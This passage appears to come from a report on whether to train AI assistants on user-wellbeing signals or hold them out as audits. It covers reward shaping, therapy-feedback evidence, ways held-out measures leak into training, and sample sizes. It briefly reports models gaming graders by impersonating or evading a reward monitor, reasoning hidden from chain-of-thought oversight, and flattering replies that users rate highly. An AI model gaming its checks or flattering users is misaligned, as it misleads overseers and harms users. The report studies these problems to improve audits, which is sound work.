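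They describe three kinds of training signal, each harder to obtain than the last. The easiest is to score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty or consider someone else's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict outcomes that matter. The hardest is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity, which requires waiting for the outcomes.

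An intermediate option is a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. A technique called potential-based shaping can use these predictions to spread a late reward over earlier replies. Suppose the model predicts a final clarity score of 50 at the start, 58 after the first reply and 54 after the second, and the user later reports 40. The two replies receive +8 and −4, and the final adjustment, from the last prediction to the reported score, is −14. The total is −10, which is the reported score minus the opening prediction. Since the assistant can't affect the opening prediction, it gains nothing overall by inflating the later ones.

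That protection depends on the user answering. If the developer uses the last prediction when the user doesn't answer, the total is +4, and the assistant can earn reward from replies that only raise the prediction. Anderson and colleagues state that shaping helps assign credit to replies but doesn't determine what the objective should be. It can't fix a survey question that users answer wrongly.

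Anderson and colleagues propose using delayed follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. This gives the developer a period of clean measurement and avoids optimising a question that never tracked anything worthwhile. But the validation may not hold once the answers become a reward, which is the failure that Goodhart's law describes. They also ask providers to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update. The results will be much easier to trust if those evaluations have stayed out of training, so a follow-up that moves into training needs a replacement.

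They also respond to the complaint that delayed outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on. They say developers already train on engagement and similar proxies, which may affect users' lives for years without anyone auditing the effects. This supports measuring outcomes more strongly than it supports training on them, since a developer could measure the harm and then remove the engagement reward that caused it. They acknowledge that any wellbeing objective contains contested values, and propose letting users choose the assistant's role, see its reasons when it disagrees with them, and overrule it. An audit also relies on contested values, but it doesn't build them into every reply the assistant gives.

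amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* proposes leaving the training to companies but changing their incentives. People would be asked after each interaction how it affected them, and AI products would be ranked publicly by the answers so that companies optimise for wellbeing. The dashboard would combine measures of feelings, psychological needs and whether people achieved what they wanted, because each is likely to miss something that another catches. That is a good reason to use several measures, but if all of them count towards a public ranking, companies have an incentive to raise every one, and no independent measure is left to show whether a rise is genuine. Ratings given straight after a conversation also share the main weakness of thumbs-ups.

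### Outcome feedback in psychotherapy

Supporters of training on wellbeing can point to psychotherapy, where measuring how people are doing and acting on the results is an established way to improve a service. Since about 2001, many clinics have had patients fill out a standard questionnaire throughout treatment, usually at every session, and passed the results to the therapist. The more advanced systems compare each patient's progress with the recovery predicted from earlier patients' scores and send a warning if the patient is "not on track".

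Therapists appear to need help identifying patients who will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists predicted that three of 550 patients would get worse, but 40 did. The review suggests that feedback may work by drawing attention to such cases, correcting therapists' optimism, and giving patients and therapists something concrete to discuss.

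The benefits are real but small. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies of 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the average patient with feedback ahead of about 56 percent of those without it. For patients who were not on track, the effect was 0.17. Dropout fell from 24.5 to 20.9 percent, but the difference in the share of patients who got worse, 4.6 against 5.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Only four studies followed patients up after treatment, and their combined effect was not significant either.

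Estimates of the effect's size vary across other meta-analyses. Those that the 2024 review compiled for whole patient groups range from 0.07, which is compatible with no effect, to 0.40 for eight studies of one system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) found an effect of 0.14 across 39 studies, very close to the 2021 figure. Because feedback is inexpensive, even an effect of this size may be worth having.

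The most useful evidence on whether to hold a measure back comes from comparing treatment effects on the questionnaire therapists saw with effects on other measures. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the effect was 0.19 when studies measured success with the questionnaire therapists saw and 0.08 when they used an independent measure. This comparison is between different studies, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and de Jong and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. A second comparison is more convincing because it draws on studies of a single feedback system. In those studies, the effect was 0.35 on the Outcome Rating Scale, the short form that patients fill in as part of the system, and 0.15 on other measures.

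The form may be more sensitive to improvement. But patients often complete it in front of their therapist, and after discussing the same few questions every week they may want to show progress. The 2024 review names this wish to please as a possible explanation. *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry*, a randomised trial with patients in crisis, avoided the problem by judging outcomes on two questionnaires other than the one used for feedback. The score that guided treatment seems to have exaggerated the benefit of treatment in these studies, even though no algorithm was optimising anyone's answers.

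The therapy results are also a poor guide to training because giving a therapist feedback on one patient differs from updating a model. The score affects the patient only through the therapist, who can look into the reasons for it and decide that it is misleading. Even in controlled trials, up to half of therapists did not use the feedback in their decisions, and in one trial a third never opened a report. A training algorithm can't decide to disregard a misleading score, and it reinforces whatever raises the score. A therapist who misreads a score harms one patient, whereas a model update that exploits a flaw in the survey affects everyone who uses the assistant. On the other hand, a developer can average thousands of answers, which removes much of the random noise found in one patient's scores, though not a bias that all the answers share.

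The closest AI equivalent of ordinary feedback is therefore an assistant that asks a user how last week's decision turned out and changes its advice to that user, with its weights unchanged. A planned trial for veterans with chronic back pain, described in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, would go further by using reinforcement learning to adjust the type and intensity of each patient's support based on daily step counts. But the algorithm chooses among forms of support rather than composing advice, and because a pedometer records the steps, it cannot easily raise its score through flattery. The researchers also intend to compare pain-related outcomes with those of standard telephone therapy, so they won't have to rely on step counts alone.

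Updating a model is more like giving a therapist feedback that changes how they treat every later patient. The evidence on whether feedback does this is thin. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, an analysis of 131 therapists in six trials, suggests that feedback makes up for some differences in skill, but this doesn't necessarily mean that therapists keep the improvement once the feedback stops. *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* (2024) leaves open whether outcome feedback can make therapist training more effective overall.

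One German trial trained therapists using a score of their competence rather than their patients' outcomes. Independent raters marked trainees' sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, and the trainees received the marks with brief suggestions for improvement. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that these trainees' competence scores improved more than those of trainees without feedback, but their patients' depression and the alliance between patient and therapist did not improve more. The trainees weren't necessarily gaming the score, since they may really have become more competent in ways that matter little to patients. But a developer who trains an assistant on graded conversations could easily raise its grades without helping users more, and couldn't detect this from the grades alone.

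### Training on some measures and holding others back

The German researchers could see the problem because they trained on one measure and judged the result by others. A developer can do the same, for example by rewarding an assistant for high marks on a rubric for frank and supportive advice, perhaps along with users' reports of progress, and keeping the regret survey to check the result. The developer would no longer be keeping every wellbeing measure out of training, but approval would not be the only thing that training rewards.

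In the earlier example, suppose that training on the rubric raises the share of good assistants from 10 to 25 percent while the regret survey keeps its likelihood ratio of 9. The odds that an assistant that passes is good are then 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1, which is a 75 percent chance. With the original pass rates, 30 percent of versions pass, so the developer needs about 3.3 attempts on average instead of 5.6. The developer gets a better assistant for less money, and can be more confident in it, than if it had kept every measure out of training.

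The weak point is the assumption that the survey keeps its ratio. Training on one measure can make another less informative if the two share flaws. If the rubric gives high marks to a soothing tone, and soothed users report less regret whatever happens to them, then training on the rubric will lower reported regret even though no one trained on the survey. If the ratio falls to 3 as a result, an assistant that passes is back to a 50 percent chance of being good. Below 3, the developer would have learned more from a pass by leaving wellbeing out of training. A mixed design therefore needs a held-out measure whose errors differ from those of the measures used in training, and a different questionnaire may not meet that condition.

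## Choosing what to hold back and closing its routes into training

What a held-out measure can reveal depends largely on how much of its error it shares with the training signals. In the earlier example, benefit has a variance of 9 and error a variance of 16, so a reply scoring 10 points above average in training benefits users by 3.6 points. If the audit score shares none of the training score's error, it will also be 3.6 points above average, matching the real benefit. If the two share half of the error variance, perhaps because a soothing tone raises both, the audit score will be 6.8 points above average, almost twice the real benefit. If they share all of it, the audit score will be the full 10 points above average.

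Error that affects only the audit score does less damage, because it averages out over enough users. A noisy survey whose errors are unrelated to the reward's errors is therefore a better audit than a precise survey that shares them.

### What makes a measure worth holding back

A held-out measure should track lasting benefit as closely as possible, as well as having errors unrelated to those of the training signals. The average length of a reply may share little error with thumbs-ups, but it is almost useless for judging whether users are better off. In its August 2026 guidance on wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic asks evaluators to state exactly what they are measuring, what counts as a pass, and where the evidence has gaps. The regret question, for example, can miss people who feel no regret because they never found out what a franker answer would have told them. A developer who has written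 this gap down will know to add a question about what the person did. Anthropic also wants results broken down by severity, which matters in an audit because the average can improve while the worst cases get worse.

The audit measure should be collected by a different method than the training signal. If the thumbs-up button and the audit question both appear at the end of a pleasant chat, the same good mood will raise both scores. Having a research team email the question four weeks later mostly avoids this. A record of whether the user sent the job application they were drafting depends even less on mood.

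When a language model scores the replies, Anthropic suggests using a different model from the ones being tested, and lists a model grading "itself or its relatives" as a common fault. An audit also needs a different grader from the one that supplied the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that an automated monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward may catch cheating early in training but miss it later. They cite models that learned to impersonate the judge or to cheat too subtly for it to detect. An audit that used the same judge would miss the same replies. Anthropic asks evaluators to check graders against human experts and report the agreement. A developer should repeat that check for each new model, because a grader that agreed with clinicians about an earlier model's replies may not agree with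 them about the new model's.

The developer also has to be able to repeat the measurement on new people. Someone who has answered a question about regret may use the assistant differently afterwards, and anyone who used the previous version may still be affected by its advice. The wording has to stay the same across versions, or the results can't be compared. Test conversations are easier to change, because a developer can run a new test on old models. OpenAI did this with its tests of monitorability (how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing), adding results for models as old as o3 to their published documentation.

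Finally, a measure is suitable to hold out only if the developer can do without it most of the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The people fixing the model needed the new evaluations, so holding them out would have made no sense. A held-out measure is for decisions made a few times a year, such as whether to release a major version or abandon a training method.

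### How strictly to hold it out

The least strict option is to keep the measure out of weight updates. Teams may not use any of its answers, scores or labels to train the model, but they can use the results to choose between versions. The developer gives up a possible source of reward and little else, and the rule prevents the fastest kind of damage. Selection can still cause slower damage, as when the best of 20 equally good models looked four points better than it was.

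A stricter rule also bars using the measure to choose a design, a prompt or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). The developer takes the measurement only once the version is final. The team then has to choose using another measure, and will sometimes choose wrongly. It might pick version A because it does slightly better on test conversations, when the survey would have shown that version B leaves fewer people with regrets.

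Data-analysis competitions on Kaggle show what this rule protects against. Competitors can check their entries repeatedly against one test set, while another is used only once. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set. Fresh data is usually costly and often impractical to obtain, according to the same paper, and for a wellbeing survey it means finding more users who are willing to answer.

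The strictest option is to seal the measure, so that the people building the model see neither the results nor, ideally, the questions until a set date, such as three months after release. Results they haven't seen can't influence their choices, even unconsciously. But the delay can harm users. If 100,000 people a month discuss a decision with the assistant, and a new version raises the regret rate from 10 to 14 percent, then 4,000 more people a month will regret their decisions, or 12,000 before anyone on the team finds out. Sealing can also hide a fault in the measure, such as a question that half the respondents misread. Someone outside the team, perhaps outside the company, could monitor the results and unseal them if they show serious harm.

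### Leaks through data and graders

The most direct leak is through reward data, but survey answers can also affect training through the choice of examples. If an engineer looking for good example conversations keeps only those whose users later reported no regret, the survey shapes the weights even though nobody used it as a score. To prevent this, the developer can store survey answers where training jobs have no permission to read them, and record where every training dataset came from. If simulated users test the live product, their conversations end up in the same logs as everyone else's, so the developer also has to label them and exclude them from training.

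Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a way of using a detector in training that may do less damage than a penalty. It confines what the model learns from flagged cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In small models with simple monitors, GRAFT could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect. Something similar might work for wellbeing measures, but a measure used this way still influences the weights, so the developer would need a different one for the audit.

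Developers can also search the training data for leaks. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), researchers needed test conversations showing failures absent from the training set. They had a language model read samples of the training conversations and look for the property that defined each test set, such as an assistant deceiving the user about errors in a function call. The model usually flagged under 1 percent of the sample, and most of those matches were false positives.

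A sample can easily miss a small leak. If one training conversation in 10,000 copies a held-out scenario, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including a copy. A text search of the whole dataset finds exact copies more reliably, and the language model can then look for paraphrases.

A model that predicts survey answers is a less obvious leak. Because answers take four weeks to arrive, a team may well want a model that reads a conversation and estimates the chance of regret. Using that estimate as a reward or to filter training data amounts to training on the survey. Fitting the predictor to half of the respondents and keeping the other half for the audit doesn't help much, because both halves answered the same question and anything that makes people under-report regret will affect both. The safest rule is to restrict any model fitted to a held-out measure in the same way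 as the measure itself. A team that needs quick predictions can fit a model to a different question, and that question then becomes a working measure.

Grader instructions can leak a measure into training even when no test data is shared. Suppose the held-out test penalises an assistant for treating "he's probably just busy" as a fact, and someone who has read the test's rubric adds a similar line to the reward grader's instructions. The next version does better on the test, but perhaps only in the situations that line describes. To avoid this, the developer can have different people write the test's rubric and the reward grader's instructions, finalise those instructions before the audit, and log the reason for every later change.

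OpenAI has recommended a similar separation for a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders penalised such reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see the model's reasoning.

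This precedent is useful because it deliberately leaves information out of the reward to keep that information useful for monitoring, but it is fairly weak. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early steps towards safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) and calls these an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says that the company has since introduced safety cases. Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't fully isolate it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can change both. Survey answers are easier to isolate because they come from people and reach the weights only if the developer's systems allow it.

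A written rule may not be enough, as Anthropic's experience with chains of thought shows. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews several incidents that Anthropic disclosed. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then.

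In a training run of a million conversations, eight percent would be 80,000, whereas the proxies in OpenAI's 2022 experiment began to do better than guessing at around 2,000 comparisons. A developer can guard against such errors by planting fake survey answers that contain a distinctive string, and having the training system stop if that string appears in a training batch or a grader's input.

### Leaks through choices

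The remaining leaks inside the company don't involve updating the weights. For example, if a team runs the held-out test on 20 checkpoints and keeps the one that scores best, it has used the test for selection. The team should instead choose a checkpoint with a working measure, record the choice, and only then run the held-out test on that checkpoint.

The system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is an even easier route. A team can try dozens of versions in a day and stop at one that passes, perhaps because it happens to mention the situations in the test. The audit should still include the system prompt. Anthropic's guidance is that an evaluation should match the product it makes claims about, so testing a model through its programming interface is the wrong way to measure risk in a consumer chatbot. The team should tune the prompt on scenarios outside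 the test, finalise it along with the model, and audit the two together. Logging every run of the held-out test would show whether anyone had used it for tuning.

Keeping the measure out of launch decisions is harder, because an audit that can never stop a release is of limited use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company runs evaluations throughout training and deployment to inform its training, launch and mitigation plans. Evaluations used that way are working measures. But even a test that the developer runs only before launch can influence the next model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, including honesty about its own actions. OpenAI hopes to train further versions from the same base model. If the people training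 them know which tests the last version failed and by how much, those results may influence how they train the new versions.

A developer can limit this by setting the pass mark beforehand and telling the team only whether the version passed. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while the name of the best of 20 checkpoints carries up to 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). Even small disclosures add up, though. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that analysts can easily overfit to a holdout set if they keep reusing it and choose each analysis based on earlier results, and it proposes a safer method. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this kind of method still leaks information through the noisy results it releases, and would quickly become unusable if analysts tested many bad hypotheses.

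### Published tests and Anthropic's grants

Anything on the public web can enter the next model's pretraining data without anyone at the company deciding to include it. OpenAI reports that this has happened with SWE-bench Verified, a public test of how well models fix real software bugs. It calls the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different one. To guard against this, a developer can keep held-out items offline and write new ones after collecting the pretraining data. If a model passes 92 percent of the published items but only 78 percent of equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned from the published ones.

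Anthropic's grant programme has this problem. Anthropic says the researchers it funds will work independently and publish their evaluations as open-source projects "that any developer can make use of". Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, reports that grants will typically be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams, and that Anthropic will not veto or embargo findings.

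These grant terms prevent the funder from burying bad results, and open code and data let other people reproduce the work, which the guidance also asks for. But the terms also make contamination more likely, although the guidance tells evaluators to avoid it. Any developer, including Anthropic, could train on the published evaluations, and a high score would then be weak evidence that its assistant is good for users.

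Keeping part of an evaluation private would help. OpenAI released data and code for its monitorability tests but noted that some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. A wellbeing researcher could publish the rubric, the grader and half of the scenarios, and keep the other half for audits. The researcher would need 200 multi-turn or 2,000 single-turn items in total for each half to meet Anthropic's suggested minimum size. If the open-source condition doesn't allow a private half, an auditor could write new scenarios for the published rubric. Either approach would catch a model that had memorised the public items, but wouldn't show whether satisfying the rubric helps users.

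The funded evaluations will therefore probably be most useful as working measures, and developers may reasonably train on some of them. Anthropic gives the example of diet and exercise advice that is fine for most people but harmful to a user who has shown signs of disordered eating. If training on a public test made every assistant better at recognizing such cases, it would be worth losing the test as an audit. Publication does less damage to a survey, because the answers come from new people each time. A developer could publish the four-week regret question and still keep the answers out of training, though a model that had learned the wording might coach users on how to respond.

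### An example with five measures

Imagine a team that is training an assistant to give personal advice. It has five measures and assigns them as follows.

| Measure | Use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric for frank, supportive replies, marked by a language model | Training | Can score every reply, and describes the behaviour the team wants |
| Thumbs-ups | Working | Arrive quickly, but can reward flattery |
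| Open-source test conversations | Working | Easy to rerun, and already public |
| Regret question after four weeks | Held out of weight updates and selection | Close to lasting benefit, with enough answers to compare versions |
| Interviews after twelve weeks | Sealed until six months after release | Different method and judge, but slow and expensive |

The team uses thumbs-ups only to spot problems. A sudden drop might mean that the assistant has started refusing ordinary questions.

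Before training, the team checks whether its rubric rewards a soothing tone, since such a tone might also lower the regret users report. The team rewrites 200 replies to sound more soothing without changing the advice, then compares the scores of the two versions. If the soothing versions score higher, the team tells the grader to ignore tone. This check doesn't use the survey, so it doesn't leak survey data into training.

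The team then trains the model, uses the test conversations to choose among eight checkpoints and tune the system prompt, and records its choice. A random group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. Four weeks later, an analyst outside the team compares regret in the two groups and reports only whether the difference is within a limit set beforehand. The survey can detect smaller differences when more people answer. If the version fails, the team doesn't release it to everyone. Rejecting a version is still a form of selection, so the team records the failure and accounts for it when interpreting a later pass.

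The interviewers don't know which version each person used. They ask what happened, for example whether someone had the difficult conversation with their partner, and human raters assess the answers. People can still misremember or leave things out, but a soothing reply is less likely to change what they say they did than how they say they feel about it.

Another team might train on the regret question and rely on the interviews for its audit. With tens of thousands of survey answers a month, this might well produce a better assistant. But 300 interviews would detect only fairly large harms, and the team would have no other held-out measure to catch smaller ones. The decision would also be hard to reverse. The team can start training on a held-out measure at any time, but later models built from the same weights will retain the effects of that training.

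## What a held-out measure can detect

An auditor can check whether training has helped users by comparing the held-out measure with the score the developer trained on. If the trained score rises between versions while the held-out measure stays flat or falls, training has probably raised the score without making users better off, and may have made them worse off. Education researchers look for the same divergence when they compare a high-stakes exam with a separate audit test.

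### Reading the two scores together

| Trained score | Held-out measure | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Users benefit more, or the two measures share an error |
| Rises | Stays flat | Most of the gain is error, or the held-out measure is too insensitive to register a benefit |
| Rises | Falls | Training has favoured replies that please people and leave them worse off |
| Stays flat | Falls | Something other than the reward has changed, such as the system prompt or the problems users bring |

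Some gap between the two scores is normal. In the earlier example, a held-out measure with unrelated errors rose by 3.6 points when the trained score rose by 10. An auditor who expected the held-out measure to rise by 10 as well would raise a false alarm, though there would be good reason to worry if it didn't rise at all.

Developers rarely know these variances, but they can estimate the expected rise before training starts. They use ordinary conversations to calculate how much the held-out measure improves, on average, with each extra point of the trained score. The estimate will be too high if easygoing users both press thumbs-up more often and regret less, whatever the assistant tells them.

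The gap between the proxy and the held-out measure usually widens before the held-out measure falls. In the earlier table based on the overoptimisation formula, the proxy score rose by one point at each step, while the gold score rose by 0.6, then by 0.2, and then fell by 0.2. An auditor who waits for a fall will notice the problem only after training has passed the best version. The drop in the gain from 0.6 to 0.2 comes a step earlier, but it is harder to measure. It depends on the averages of three versions, with the middle one counted twice, so detecting it takes three times as many people per version as detecting a difference of the same size between two versions.

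### Comparing versions side by side

Suppose the regret rate is 10 percent among people who used the old version in May and 14 percent among people who used the new version in June. The new version may give worse advice, or June users may have faced harder decisions, or a news story may have brought in first-time users.

To tell these apart, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and runs both over the same weeks. If regret also rises, to 13 percent, among people who kept the old version, the new version accounts for only one of the four points. Random assignment works because the two groups differ only by chance in age, temperament, the kind of decision they face and everything else that affects regret.

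The developer should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to one version until they answer the survey, because someone who has talked to both versions may regret a decision that both shaped. The comparison should include everyone assigned to a version, even those who stopped using it. If a tactless version drives away the people it upsets, counting only those who remain will make it look better than it is.

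A randomised comparison shows that the version caused the difference, but a new release may have new pretraining data, a new system prompt and a new reward, and versions often differ in several such ways. To attribute the difference to the reward, the developer has to train versions that differ only in the reward, as Meta did when it varied the weight on predicted love reactions. If Meta had also asked those users about regret four weeks later, it could have estimated how a stronger reward for love reactions affected their regret.

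Comparing versions also can't reveal an effect that both versions have. To detect such an effect, some people have to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them (84.4 percent) named productivity as their most frequent use. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

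Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was still there (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This estimate is larger than the earlier one, but the p-values imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 for the earlier estimate and −0.30 to −0.03 for the later one, so the effect may not have grown. Participants also knew they were giving something up, which could have prompted some of them to make plans with friends. Still, the result suggests that an audit comparing two versions of an assistant could miss some harms. If an assistant leaves people lonelier because they ask it questions they would otherwise ask a colleague, a franker version may do so just as much as a flattering one, and the comparison would show no difference.

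### How many people have to answer

Answers to a survey vary from person to person, so two groups will differ a little even if they used the same version. If n people answer in each group, chance gives the difference between the averages a typical error, the standard error, of √(2/n) standard deviations. By convention, researchers call a difference significant at the 5 percent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in 5 percent of surveys if the versions are equal. For 80 percent of surveys to exceed that limit (a power of 80 percent), the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting the true difference δ equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

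n = 2 × 2.80² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

people for each version.

| Difference between versions, in standard deviations | Answers needed per version | Share of the other group that the average user of the better version is ahead of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 | 58% |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | 54% |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 | 52% |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. With the 300 interviews in the earlier example, split evenly between two versions, an auditor could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more. Giving therapists regular feedback on their patients improved symptoms by about 0.15 standard deviations. The difference between one chatbot version and the next in their effect on life satisfaction is probably smaller than that, so an auditor who uses a life satisfaction scale should plan for the sample sizes in the two lower rows.

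For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of answers needed depends on the two percentages being compared. Detecting a rise in regret from 10 to 14 percent takes about 1,030 answers per version, while a rise from 10 to 11 percent takes about 14,700. If one person in ten answers, the developer has to write to about 10,300 people per version in the first case and 147,000 in the second. A large company could manage that, but a small one probably could not.

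A developer can sometimes use fewer participants by asking the same people about their life satisfaction before and after, and adjusting for their first answer. When the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 800 people per version instead of 1,570. This doesn't help with the regret question, because people can't answer it before they've made the decision.

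The groups needn't be equal in size either. About 870 responses from users of the new version are enough to detect an effect of 0.1 if 7,850 users of the old version also respond. This takes many more responses in total than equal groups would, but fewer users receive advice from an assistant that may be worse.

Adding measures further increases the number of people needed. With five independent measures, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. Testing each at 1 percent lowers that chance to about 5 percent but requires about 50 percent more people. It is usually better to choose one measure beforehand as the basis for the decision and treat the others as background.

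A small survey can miss a large harm. If 300 people answer for each version, and 10 percent report regret with the old version and 14 percent with the new, the difference isn't statistically significant. But its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 9, so regret could have nearly doubled. A developer who reported "no significant effect on users" would be correct, but readers could wrongly conclude that the new version did no harm.

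The rule for passing therefore matters as much as the sample. A lenient rule passes any version unless the survey shows statistically significant harm. A strict rule passes a version only if the confidence interval rules out harm above a limit set beforehand. Suppose 10 percent of new versions are good, meaning they serve users as well as the old one, and the rest are worse by 0.1 standard deviations. If the limit is also 0.1, Bayes' theorem gives the following chances that a passing version is good.

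| Answers per version | Lenient rule | Strict rule | Good versions that the strict rule rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12% | 51% | 77% |
| 1,570 | 35% | 78% | 20% |
| 3,140 | 83% | 81% | 2% |

With 300 answers, a pass under the lenient rule is almost worthless as evidence, because 77 percent of the harmful versions also pass. A pass under the strict rule is still informative at that sample size, but the rule rejects most of the good versions. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for a larger survey under the strict rule and to run a small one under the lenient rule. These figures assume that the survey's only errors are random. A larger sample can't correct for replies that soothe people into reporting less regret.

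### Approval and harm in real conversations

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) contains the largest comparison of users' ratings with another measure of how an assistant affects them. It analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto used an automated tool to look for conversations that could impair a user's ability to form accurate beliefs, judge by their own values or act on those values. They called this risk disempowerment potential. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* recounts one of their examples, in which a user going through a difficult period asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude might agree without asking more, tell the user to put self-protection first, or draft a confrontational message that the user sends word for word.

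The Decoder reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, and health and wellness.

Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that users gave potentially disempowering conversations more favourable ratings than others, using the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reward some of the replies that the study flagged. The milder forms of disempowerment matter more here than the severe ones because they occur in about one in 50 or 70 conversations, so they can contribute a noticeable share of the ratings.

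But the evidence shows only a potential for harm. Nobody followed up with these users to find out whether they had come to believe something false or acted against their own values, and Futurism notes that the researchers did not confirm any harm. A user may have thought about the partner's behaviour for months before asking, in which case agreeing with them may have been right. The researchers also did not compare versions of the model. They found that ratings and flags were correlated within one week's conversations, which suggests but does not demonstrate what training on the ratings would do.

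The same study shows why random assignment matters. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and Anthropic couldn't say why. The Decoder lists several possible reasons, including changes in who uses Claude and which conversations receive feedback, and users becoming comfortable enough to bring up more sensitive topics. Later models might also have been worse. If Anthropic had given a random group the older model during the same weeks, the difference between the groups would have shown how much of the rise came from the model.

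Two studies that Anderson and colleagues cite measured more than ratings of the conversation. In the one by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed an assistant's advice but were no better off. A developer might easily have counted the advice they took as a success, since people don't usually follow advice they think is bad. The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one piece of advice rarely changes a person's general wellbeing by much, and detecting a real but small benefit would take thousands of participants.

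The other study, by Cheng and colleagues, is more useful to an auditor. Its sycophantic models lowered users' intentions to act for the good of others, but would probably do well on the measures companies watch most. A user who has become dependent on such a model comes back more often, so a company tracking weekly visits would see the harm as growth. Because intentions are only what people expect to do, auditors could also ask users a few weeks later whether they had apologised or called.

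### Anthropic's study of life satisfaction

*Wellbeing and AI use*, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, measured wellbeing directly. Anthropic describes the study as an early attempt to find out whether AI is good for the people who use it. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction and three psychological needs (confidence in one's capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships). It also interviewed participants using a version of Claude built for interviewing, and looked at their account usage data.

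*Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of the March participants said their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same as in surveys of the American and world populations. Wellbeing was almost unrelated to how long people spent with Claude or how many conversations they had. People who said they used AI deliberately or felt in control of their use tended to report higher wellbeing, and people who felt resigned to AI tended to report lower. Between March and September, life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships did not change significantly, while confidence in one's capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale.

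Claude's behaviour changed more. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that 8 percent of women's conversations in the spring contained flattering replies, compared with 2.6 percent of men's. By September, the figures had fallen to 1 percent for women and 0.5 percent for men.

Most of the flattery disappeared, and life satisfaction stayed the same. These results do not show that flattery has no effect on people's lives or that Claude is harmless. They also do not show that Claude or the drop in flattery did anyone any good.

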